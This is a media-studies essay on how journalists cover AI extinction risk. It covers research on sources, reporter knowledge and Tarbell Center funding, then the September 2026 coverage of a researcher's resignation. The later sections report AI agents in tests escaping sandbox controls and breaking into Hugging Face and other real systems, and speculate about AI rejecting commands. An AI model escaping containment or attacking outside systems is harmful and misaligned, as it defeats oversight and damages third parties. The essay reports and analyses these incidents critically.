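Content analysis cannot establish whether the share of coverage presenting AI as a catastrophic threat is too low or too high. Calling 3% neglect or 7% hysteria requires a view of how likely a catastrophe is and how news should divide its attention between a small chance of an enormous harm and the near certainty of a smaller one. An article count also gives equal weight to a magazine cover and a two-paragraph agency item, although thousands of times more people may have seen the cover.

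The counts also don't show why a reporter chose a frame. In the four versions of the claim, the cause is missing knowledge, company contacts or training programmes, and any of these could produce the same 7%. Testing them would require linking each article to its reporter, but Ryazanov and colleagues didn't keep the authors' names, and Allaham and colleagues compare countries and political leanings rather than reporters. Bylines would also leave out the editor who ordered the piece and wrote the headline.

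Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 people who work with AI, 13 of them twice. One said of "catastrophic" and similarly big words, "I switch off completely". The researchers also suspect that readers easily reduce a warning such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" to "superintelligence is coming", which investors hear as good news. They cite Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

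## Who is quoted, who writes, and who pays for training

Journalists who write about AI rely heavily on sources, so their choice of sources may shape the coverage more than their own knowledge does. Researchers have studied those choices since 2018, mainly to find out whether companies dominate news about AI, and have found that they do in Britain and the United States. But most of the evidence comes from before ChatGPT, when company sources normally praised products and rarely warned of extinction.

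### Industry sources and a few famous professors

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the earliest of these studies, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets, or 760 articles according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, ranging from running shoes to brain preservation. People from industry made up a third of the sources, nearly twice the share of academics and six times that of people in government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Musk was then both selling AI and warning that it could destroy humanity, so even this commercial coverage may have included some discussion of catastrophe.

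The follow-up study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), found that a few academics receive most of the news mentions within a group of highly cited AI researchers. Brennen and three colleagues took the 150 academics in each of Britain and the United States who had the most Google Scholar citations in AI and related fields, and searched for their names in 34 British and 80 American news outlets, going back to 1980. The ten academics whom journalists mentioned most received 77% of all mentions in the British group and 70% in the American one. These are not shares of all the attention that AI experts get, because the study counted only academics in the two groups. The academics mentioned most were also largely different people from the ones cited most by other academics. The ten most cited received only 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United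 States. These findings are narrower than the claim for which Ryazanov and colleagues cite the study, that 70% of the media attention in both countries goes to the ten most cited AI scholars.

The researchers found no relationship between citations and news mentions. Ties to industry were the strongest predictor of mentions. Only 49 of the 300 academics had such ties, but they received about 65% of the mentions. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that academics with ties received about 35 times as many mentions as those without in Britain, and 21 times as many in the United States. These estimates are very uncertain, so they show only that the advantage was large. More than half of the 300 never appeared in the news.

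The British technology journalists the researchers interviewed gave fairly mundane reasons for this. One said that when you find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, you stick with them for perhaps too long. Some regularly wrote stories from press releases. A tabloid reporter described reworking material that other outlets had gathered, so one appearance in the news can easily lead to several more. Company press offices probably help, but companies also hire academics who are already famous, which would produce the same correlation.

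For coverage of catastrophic risk, I think the concentration of mentions matters more than the industry ties. Twelve of the 300 academics received 64% of the mentions. When coverage relies on so few people, two or three of them changing their minds can alter what the public hears, even if reporters' knowledge stays the same. The public warnings from Hinton and Bengio in 2023 may have had this effect. Ryazanov and colleagues found that talk of AI centred more on experts and political leaders after ChatGPT's release, which loosely fits this idea.

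Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, a 2024 analysis of the *New York Times*, found that 67% of the people quoted still worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. That category would normally include both campaigners against algorithmic bias and the nonprofits behind the extinction warnings, so neither group could be said to be crowding the other out of the paper.

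### When only the developers speak

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined whether sources in news stories had a stake in the product under discussion. They studied 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students recorded whether each article gave more weight to the benefits of AI or to its costs. The study counted sources as "invested" if they were developing or selling the AI in question. This included university researchers describing their own systems.

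| Sources in the article | Number of articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested people | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people, or no sources at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of a story affects both its tone and its sources. A reporter writing up a new product calls the developer, and a reporter looking into discrimination calls the people who suffered it. Articles with outside voices may therefore be more critical because of their subjects. The bottom row also combines articles that quote outsiders with articles that quote nobody, many of which are presumably opinion columns. For both reasons, the 12% can't be the effect of talking to independent experts.

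Articles that cited researchers or engineers with no company affiliation emphasised benefits only somewhat less often than articles that cited company people (43% versus 51%). Vicsek and colleagues explain this by noting that many of the academics were talking about things they had built themselves. Articles that featured former employees, politicians or activists were much more critical, although only eight of the 208 articles featured activists.

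About 11 articles cited only people invested in AI but still dwelt on its drawbacks, because the journalists added their own objections. This happened in 38% of the articles that cited only invested people at the *New York Times* and 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*. The numbers are tiny, but this is the closest the study comes to isolating what a reporter adds to a story. The critical reporters may have known more about AI than the others, or their editors may just have liked criticism.

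This coverage rarely discussed catastrophe. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to the existence of humanity, and the word "superintelligence", when it appeared, was usually an example of overselling. Disappointment with AI was more common than excitement. In June 2022 Karen Hao and a colleague reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations". Their warning about exaggerated claims may well have been fair, but ChatGPT came out five months later. Some of the best-informed coverage in the country had been preparing readers for slow, modest progress, which counts against the idea that expertise would have led the press to foresee what was coming.

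The study can't be used to determine whether the same pattern holds for coverage of extinction risk, because its invested sources were promoting products and the articles that relied on them were mostly cheerful. By the middle of 2023, the heads of the leading laboratories were promoting products and signing a statement about extinction at the same time. If reporters mainly reproduce what their sources tell them, stories that quote only AI executives should have become both more enthusiastic and more alarming. Vicsek and colleagues call this mix of huge expectations and catastrophic consequences "doomsday hype". They think that coverage after ChatGPT amplified it, but they leave the measurement to later research.

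### How many people write about AI

A few people also do much of the writing. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, collected 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. The articles had 1,098 authors, an average of fewer than three articles each, but a handful of "A.I. alpha journalists" wrote far more. Cade Metz, who moved from *Wired* to the *Times*, wrote close to 200, roughly a sixth of the two publications' articles in the sample. The work was spread more evenly at the *Guardian*, where few writers produced more than 20 articles.

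Most of the 1,098 writers probably wrote about AI once or twice and then went back to their usual subjects. Critics can blame poor coverage on these generalists or on insiders such as Metz and the other regulars.

Nguyen and Hekman also scored the language of the articles as positive or negative. On average, the language was slightly positive in the two technology publications and slightly negative in the two newspapers. This is roughly what one would expect if familiarity with technology made journalists less alarmed. Nguyen and Hekman instead suggest that both newspapers lean left and so take a harsher view of technology companies. Four outlets are too few to decide between these explanations.

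In *The case for journalism on AI*, Hashim estimates that the world has about 20 full-time AI reporters, excluding the fellows his own organisation supports. Elsewhere the Tarbell Center estimates that there are "just a few dozen". Neither figure comes with a list of names or a definition, and the count depends heavily on the definition. For example, it might or might not include a financial reporter who follows Nvidia's share price all day. In an interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *Covering AI* (2026), the reporter Svea Eckert said many newsrooms are "still struggling or improvising". She wants journalists who can both understand and explain the technology, and she thinks the hype-or-doom story often comes from the companies themselves.

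People also disagree about where these few journalists should work. Max Read wants journalists to keep their distance from the industry, but an interviewee in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) complains that too few of them live near it. "You wouldn't cover the White House from San Francisco," she says, adding that she learns more about AI from Twitter and Substack than from any mainstream outlet. Her comparison is odd, because critics have long accused the White House press corps of getting too close to the people it covers.

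*The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence*, a February 2026 column in the *Irish Times*, said that business and technology journalists had followed the hype, while cultural commentators had responded with a scepticism that was "curiously uninformed" about the technology. The columnist thinks the commentators' worries about capitalism, jobs and the environment are justified, but complains that they project those worries onto AI instead of looking at it. This is one columnist's observation, without a count of articles. If it's accurate, it supports Hashim's view that people dismiss AI because they don't know much about it.

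But the column's main example of how knowledge changes people's views is a remark by Joshua Batson, a mathematician at Anthropic, about the company's new employees. He says that after two weeks close to its model Claude, they realise that they "had no idea". They may have learned something important, but they had also just joined the company and spent that time among people who already thought its product was astonishing, which may have influenced them. Ezra Klein's conversations with people from the laboratories can be read in the same two ways.

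The split also makes it harder to compare specialists with generalists. Technology reporters mostly write news, which needs sources, while cultural commentators mostly write opinion, which doesn't, so some of the difference between them will come from the kind of article they write. A fair comparison would have to look at news stories and opinion columns separately.

### The missing test

None of these studies measures what reporters know about AI, which is what the argument is about. The obvious test is to quiz a large number of reporters on AI and compare how high and low scorers write about its dangers. A brief search turned up no survey or interview study that does this. Without one, the claim that ignorance makes journalists alarmist and the claim that it makes them dismissive are both guesses.

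The closest study is *Is Fear Born of Ignorance?* (Sabus, Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri, 2025), a survey of British journalists. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited about 19,000 journalists and received 1,004 usable responses. Six questions tested what the journalists knew about AI, whereas most surveys ask people how much they think they know. The average score was 3.4 out of 6. The journalists also rated AI as an opportunity for journalism and as a threat to it, on separate five-point scales because a person can believe both. The average ratings were 2.7 for opportunity and 3.8 for threat. According to the University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI as a threat, new RISJ research reveals*, 62% saw it as a threat.

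Journalists who did better on the quiz were somewhat more likely to see AI as an opportunity but not significantly less likely to see it as a threat, so on this evidence the answer to the question in the title is no. Journalists in newsrooms that already used AI a lot tended to be less fearful, and working in such a newsroom predicted optimism better than knowledge did (standardised coefficients of 0.32 and 0.17).

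I would be very cautious about applying this result to the threat of extinction. The researchers asked about AI as a threat to journalism, and a reporter who understands exactly how a language model works can still lose a job to one. Knowledge, openness to new experiences and the newsroom's use of AI together explained only about 3% of the variation in how threatened the journalists felt. A six-question quiz is also a crude measure, which tends to make real relationships look weaker than they are. Most importantly, the researchers asked about attitudes and didn't look at what the journalists had written, and someone who is terrified of AI can still write a calm article about it, particularly with a calm editor.

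Interviews could help show how journalists' knowledge affects what they write. Kuai (2025), in *Navigating the AI Hype*, interviewed 18 Chinese journalists in depth about how they picture AI and how they see their role in reporting on it. That is too few to compare well-informed journalists with badly informed ones, but similar interviews with journalists who write stories about AI causing human extinction would be useful. In 2022, Nguyen and Hekman called for more research on journalists' own views.

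### Reporters who were worried before they started

Even a good quiz wouldn't settle the question if researchers gave it only once, because the reporters who ask for the AI beat may be the ones who were already worried.

Suppose that a newspaper group has 200 reporters, 50 of whom already worry about an AI catastrophe. The group then expands its AI coverage, and 40% of the worried reporters and 10% of the other 150 move to the AI beat, but no reporter changes their mind about the risk.

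| Invented example | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reporters | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| All other reporters | 30 | 135 | 18% |

A researcher who surveyed the group at this point would find that AI reporters were three times as likely to be worried as their colleagues. The difference would come only from which reporters had moved to the AI beat, though it would look as if covering AI had changed their minds.

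Selection can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose a year on the beat reassures five of the 20 worried reporters and frightens none of the others. The share of AI reporters who are worried falls to 15 out of 35, or 43%, still more than twice the share elsewhere in the company. Experience has made these reporters calmer, as Weiss-Blatt's argument implies, but comparing specialists with generalists would suggest that it had made them more worried.

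The percentages are arbitrary, and real newsrooms might differ. If mostly sceptics volunteered for the AI beat, specialists would look as if learning the facts had made them less worried. In either case, the articles the same reporters wrote in their previous jobs, which are public, would help show whether the beat had changed their views.

### The Tarbell Center

On an ordinary beat, reporters and their editors do the selecting. In AI coverage, an outside organisation, the Tarbell Center, is also involved. Its fellowship gives journalists training, a $50,000 stipend and a nine-month placement in a newsroom. *The case for journalism on AI*, by someone who had recently joined the center's staff, lists nine hosts, including *TIME*, Bloomberg and the *Guardian*. The center also awards established journalists grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual pieces of work, according to its *Fund in-depth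 reporting on AI and its impacts*. It publishes Transformer, which Hashim edits.

Much of the money comes from people who worry about advanced AI. *Editorial standards and ethics* names the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as Transformer's main funder. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists as funders the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The institute recommended a $150,000 grant for reporting on "current & future harms from AI", according to its *Tarbell* (2025). Its suggested topics include frontier models, the inner workings of AI companies and their lobbying, all of which a newspaper could want to cover without having any view on extinction.

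The best-documented complaint came from OpenAI, which, Tani reported, privately told NBC News that the reporter on one of its stories was a Tarbell fellow and that the story mentioned one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI objected to the source of the money, not to the reporting, and NBC quietly added a disclosure. I think OpenAI was right on this point, since readers should know when a group in a story has helped fund the reporter's employer. The institute's $150,000 was for grants to established journalists, not for fellows' salaries, but that is a fine distinction to expect readers to make, and money for one programme can free up money for another.

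Critics on the American right go much further. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls the center part of a "Billionaire-Backed AI Fear Factory" and says the center pays an average of more than $7,600 per article. Most of the piece is invective, and it examines none of the articles the center paid for. Its one serious argument is that an organisation that chooses which reporters to pay has no need to interfere with what they write.

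Tarbell's defence is mostly that it doesn't interfere in the journalism it funds. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy" from the center, and its website says that it doesn't choose fellows for "ideological alignment". A panel of journalists assesses grant applications. A notice of one round in Creative Writing News describes the panel as independent and names five members, among them Casey Newton and an editor at the *Wall Street Journal*. Two others are Hashim, an editor at Tarbell, and Timothy B. Lee, whose publication Understanding AI is listed as a fellowship host. All five are experienced journalists and may judge proposals very well, but the panel is not fully independent of Tarbell because Hashim works there.

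The evidence on how Tarbell selects fellows also reflects worse on it than the evidence on interference. For the placements that began in September 2025, Tarbell said it was looking for people concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Its fundraising pitch on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, is titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* and lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI arriving within 20 years as one of the problems with current coverage. An organisation can hold that view and still pick fair-minded reporters, but it can't easily claim that its fellows are a random sample of journalists.

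People close to the center disagree about how far this should go. *The case for journalism on AI* originally argued that the press was failing, citing articles that treated AGI as marketing hype. A commenter replied that support for journalism should never depend on a reporter's views about the speed of AI development, and that sceptics were often right about the companies. The author accepted most of this and conceded that the marketing claim was "not baseless". The post also says that journalism may not suit people who only want to broadcast their conclusions.

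The critics rarely say who else would pay for the work. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes approvingly in Freethink, argues that shallow or sensational stories about technology cost less to produce and often attract more readers. If he's right, a newsroom that gave up outside money might publish cheaper stories about AI, with more help from company press offices, and those stories wouldn't necessarily be calmer.

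Donors also pay for stories about AI's current effects. In April 2026 the Daily Caller News Foundation reported accusations of a conflict of interest over the *Guardian*'s series on how AI is changing work, which had funding from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. The *Guardian* replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funders and its editorial decisions, according to BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026). The dispute is nearly the same as the one over Tarbell, although it concerns coverage of jobs rather than extinction. If donors' money is a reason to distrust coverage of existential risk, it is equally a reason to distrust some of the coverage of immediate harms.

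Tarbell's potential influence looks small compared with the number of articles published, but large compared with the number of AI reporters. At The Dossier's average price, the Future of Life Institute's $150,000 would buy about 20 articles, while Vicsek and colleagues found ten times as many in three newspapers in a quiet year. But if Hashim is right that the world has about 20 full-time AI reporters, one Tarbell fellow at each of the nine hosts would increase their number by almost half.

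## The September 2026 wave of extinction coverage

The article counts stop in 2024, and most of the research on sources is older. On 8 September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and a colleague gave a numerical estimate of the risk. Within a week, American network presenters were opening their programmes with the story. Specialist and generalist journalists had to report on the same few statements at about the same time, so comparing their coverage gives some idea of how much difference specialist knowledge made.

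### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. The models worked as agents, which could run commands and take other actions without a person approving each one, in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got around the controls and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up whose site stores AI models and code, according to Hall's *Scientific American* article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that hundreds of agents worked together on the attack.

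Journalists could tell this as a story about machines or about a company. On 4 September the presenter of *Washington Week with The Atlantic* compared it to the moment in the *Terminator* films when the computer system Skynet becomes self-aware, but he also asked whether a new technology was causing unnecessary fear. Josh Tyrangiel, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, said in a clip on PBS that the agents had suddenly stopped and nobody knew why, and that someone at OpenAI might have unplugged the model by accident. He then asked what such agents could do to power grids and the banking system.

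The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, described the incident differently. She said that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet and could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Both versions are accurate but incomplete. The Skynet comparison omits the disabled safeguards, and Mitchell's account barely explains why the agents went after a real company once they were out. Television didn't have to choose the Skynet version. Amanpour and Company (2026) had asked Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, about the incident on 3 September.

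Anthropic had similar trouble. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It described them more as operational failures than as failures of alignment, which means getting a model's behaviour and apparent goals to match what people want. In the week of the resignation it reported a fourth incident and, as Hall notes, shifted the emphasis to alignment. It now said that the faulty set-up had given the models the opportunity, but that their own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to take it. A reporter who relied on the company's account would have given one explanation in July and nearly the opposite in September.

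### Coxon's posts and Hubinger's number

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. In the posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) He wrote that those building it "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private.

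Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Other employees of the big laboratories backed Coxon and Hubinger, though Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what his own probability of literal extinction was. Zeteo listed nine people who were warning about the risk, so its list can't show how common that view is inside the companies.

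The story spread through news outlets as well as X. Coxon had given Ramkumar an exclusive interview for the *Wall Street Journal* on the day he resigned. On Wednesday he spoke to Axios and to Anderson Cooper on CNN, while Geoffrey Hinton discussed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, a commentary in *Fortune*, that X had counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post by Thursday afternoon. The reporters in her message group, who don't cover technology, were asking her about the apocalypse.

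News outlets had reported similar warnings before. CNN (2025) had carried a "doomsday warning" from researchers a year earlier. When Anthropic's lead safety researcher resigned in February 2026, ABC ran a four-minute item, Good Morning America's *Top AI researcher warns 'world is in peril'* (2026). The next day it ran a second item of three and a half minutes, Good Morning America's *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'* (2026), in which an Axios AI reporter explained the story. ABC's first item on Coxon, Good Morning America's *Insiders' new AI warning* (2026), was shorter, at 91 seconds.

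In the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why so many earlier warnings hadn't had the same effect. Ramkumar's answer was that Coxon was leaving the industry, that his claims were unusually severe and that they followed several real break-ins. Forlini also pointed to Hubinger's quick agreement and to existing worries about data centres and jobs. These explanations are guesses made within two days of the event, but they all concern the warning and its timing, and none depends on a change in how much journalists knew since February.

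### The slowdown calls and the "hoax"

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon echoed him. On Monday Microsoft published a code of conduct under which AI "should not exceed human control", and the UN human rights chief asked governments and companies to act urgently. Share prices fell. President Trump responded the same day with six social media posts, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, wilder than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam", and asked why AI companies wanted rules that would bankrupt them.

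That gave newsrooms a story they knew how to cover. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) wrote for Axios that Trump was recasting a years-long debate in the language of hoaxes and traitors he had used for a decade. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Political reporters can describe such a quarrel accurately without knowing whether either side is right about AI. AFP's report includes plenty of politics, China's spy chief, and the opinions of a New Yorker and a consultant from Memphis, but it doesn't quote any independent AI researcher. It mentions that Trump dismissed climate change "in the face of scientific evidence" but gives readers no comparable guidance about AI.

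### The same claim in different newsrooms

The table compares six treatments of the warning. The quotations from NBC and ABC come from a hostile Fox News column, *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), which quoted a few striking lines. Either network may therefore have explained more than the table shows.

| Coverage | Main voices | Treatment of the 10% estimate | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
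| PBS News Hour, 9 September | Coxon's post, Ramkumar | Described possible steps to extinction and stressed uncertainty | Generalist anchor interviewing a technology reporter |
| BBC *Newsnight*, 9 September | Geoffrey Hinton | Hinton called it "not unreasonable" | Generalist presenter |
| *Fortune* (Forlini), 10 September | Coxon, Hubinger, the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz | Repeated it without explanation | Senior AI reporter |
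| *Scientific American* (Hall), 11 September | Coxon, Hubinger, two security specialists | Repeated it, then turned to the recorded incidents | Science magazine; byline gives no beat |
| NBC's *Today*, 14 September | Josh Tyrangiel | No figure in the lines Fox quoted | Generalist anchor interviewing a journalist |
| ABC's *World News Tonight*, 15 September | Trump, "a former AI researcher" | Repeated it and credited the wrong kind of source | Generalist anchor |

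Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with the words "Doomsday warning!" and asked Tyrangiel how worried people should be. "Extremely worried," he said, and he described the Hugging Face attack. Tyrangiel was a journalist, not a researcher, so Guthrie was asking another journalist for an expert judgement. Earlier in the year, PBS had featured him as the author of *AI for Good*, about how the technology was saving lives, and had presented his argument as a case against "AI doomerism".

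The next evening, David Muir of ABC contrasted Trump's remark with a warning "from a former AI researcher" of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in a decade. The estimate was Hubinger's, and he still worked at Anthropic. Briefly, a South African general news site, made a similar mistake in *Shut It Down*, which calls him a former Anthropic employee. The error matters because a warning carries different weight when the person giving it is in charge of the unsolved problem and still works for the company than when he has quit. But the error doesn't obviously make the story more frightening, and many viewers would probably find the correct version worse.

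Specialists made mistakes too. Ramkumar, who had broken the story, told PBS that one of Anthropic's top scientists had said "we think" there was a more than 10% chance of extinction. Hubinger had written "I personally think", so the change turned one man's estimate into something like a company position. Geoff Bennett, the anchor, then appeared to attribute the figure to Coxon. Even so, their seven-minute conversation was one of the better explanations viewers got. Bennett asked whether the claim concerned a chain of events involving a much more capable future system rather than today's chatbots. Ramkumar said yes, and described AI that improves itself, learns to reject commands, and might then decide that humans aren't necessary to its objectives. He also said all this was hard to predict.

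Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the best account of what the 10% figure meant to the people using it. It explained that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios then weakened this explanation by listing other people's figures as if they measured the same thing. Hinton's 10% to 20% was for extinction, but Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

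Ball complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which looked as if he had plucked it "out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". The claim about probabilities is too strong, because people routinely use them to express how confident they are about events that have never happened, and no record of past extinctions could supply a frequency. But the criticism of the interviewers is fair, since such an estimate can always be broken into steps. Suppose, for example, that someone puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 60%, the chance that people then lose control of it at 40%, and the chance that everybody dies as a result at 50%. Multiplying these gives 12%. Someone who agrees about everything except control, and puts the chance of losing it at 10%, gets 3%. A reporter who asked for the steps would have found out what the disagreement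 was about, without having to know much about machine learning.

Forlini objected instead that Coxon's posts were vague and offered no proof and nothing that the public or regulators could act on. He named no project that governments should shut down, proposed no legislation, and produced no emails in which executives dismissed a danger. So she argued that he was more likely to create anxiety than change. The evening before, Ramkumar had reported that Coxon wanted the United States, China and other leading economies to agree on a coordinated slowdown if AI became too powerful. Ramkumar thought this was a long shot, and it isn't a bill that anyone could vote on, but it is an answer to Forlini's headline, which asked what people are supposed to do.

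Her demand for proof is harder to meet. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later. That fear is reasonable, but it does not fit easily with his public accusation that neither company was acting responsibly, and it would have been worth asking him about the difference. The complaint about vagueness continued into December, when Jennifer O'Connell (2026) objected in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* that the people issuing warnings never named companies to shut down or individuals to punish.

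*Scientific American* largely avoided the problem by asking about events that had already happened. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He wouldn't predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring. She said existing defences were developed to stop human attackers, who have to sleep, and she thought 10,000 coordinating agents would eventually find a way in.

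These sources were independent in that they didn't build the models, but they worked for companies that sell security. Hall tells readers that both companies had signed an open letter on cyberdefence that OpenAI released. More importantly, knowing how to stop break-ins doesn't make someone an authority on whether a future superintelligence would kill everyone. By choosing these sources, *Scientific American* replaced a question that nobody can answer with one that its experts could. This made the article more informative, though someone who takes Coxon seriously could object that it didn't address his main claim.

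Headlines on the same facts ranged from sober to mocking. PBS ran the Associated Press report as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), while Gizmodo, a technology site, ran *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Some of the science fiction references came from Coxon rather than editors. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill*, he said that AI development didn't look that different from *Terminator*.

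### Marketing and distraction

Critics had been saying for months that the warnings were a way of selling AI. In June, in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport accused the industry of frightening people about its own products. In September, Mark O'Connell's *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) argued that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and help the industry attract investment. The timing encouraged suspicion, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion.

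Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. He had worked there for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned their shares. He did keep shares in OpenAI, so he still had some financial stake in the industry, although accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to raise their value. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. We can't infer much from either statement about why Amodei or Altman spoke up. The fall in share prices suggests that investors didn't see the warnings as good news that week, but a few days of trading can't show how such warnings affect a company's value over several years.

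The political version of the accusation contradicts itself, so at least part of it is wrong. According to Ramkumar, Sacks thinks companies such as Anthropic use alarm to win regulation that suits them, but Trump said the same regulation would bankrupt them.

Bode makes the fullest case that the coverage served the industry, whatever the motives behind it. He argues that it overstated what the software could do, made protectionist laws more likely, made executives seem less responsible for their decisions, and let news outlets chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful. He is scathing about the press for building a news cycle around Coxon, who had been at Anthropic "all of four months", but this leaves out most of Coxon's three years in the field. Bode also describes Coxon's main concern as software that has already become sentient and escaped human control, whereas Coxon told CNN that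 he was scared by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what current models could do. Bode makes a stronger point when he notes that Coxon went on Fox News and agreed with Trump that people had overplayed doomsday scenarios about global warming. This is a useful reminder that expertise in training language models doesn't extend to the climate.

Lennard declines to guess whether the executives were sincere. She argues that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, and finds its timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The coverage only partly supports her. AFP's report on the "hoax" posts also covered the opposition to data centres, and Axios said that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction became a topic. If Forlini is right,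 those worries made people readier to believe Coxon, so the immediate harms helped the extinction story gain acceptance. Experiments and polls, unlike a reading of headlines, can test whether the story then drew concern away from those harms.

The Fox News column objected that the networks were offering "forecasts, not facts". It was right about the tone, but an agent attack on a real company and a call for a slowdown from the heads of three competing AI companies are both facts. A news programme would have been negligent to ignore them because they implied a forecast. Fox's own programmes didn't ignore them. Nine days before the column appeared, Fox News Radio published an interview with Coxon in *One on One* (Markey, 2026) and introduced him as a researcher warning of an existential threat to humanity.

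### Whether insiders count as experts

Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and weren't marketing anything. He objects to the assumption that people who build AI must know where it is heading. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to the OpenAI hack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had, since the answer drew on no inside knowledge. In a longer essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire responding to Hinton's endorsement of the 10% figure with "Wow. Oh my god." He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who regretted "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

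His argument is stronger if it separates two of Coxon's claims. The first was that people in the laboratories privately believe AI could kill everyone. Coxon was an excellent source on this because he had worked in two of the laboratories, and colleagues promptly confirmed that at least some of them believed it. The second was that the danger is real. Years of training models may help someone judge how fast the technology is improving, but they don't confer much authority on how societies would respond to it, or on whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) conflated the two claims by reporting that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance of AI wiping out humanity, which presented Hubinger's opinion as a fact.

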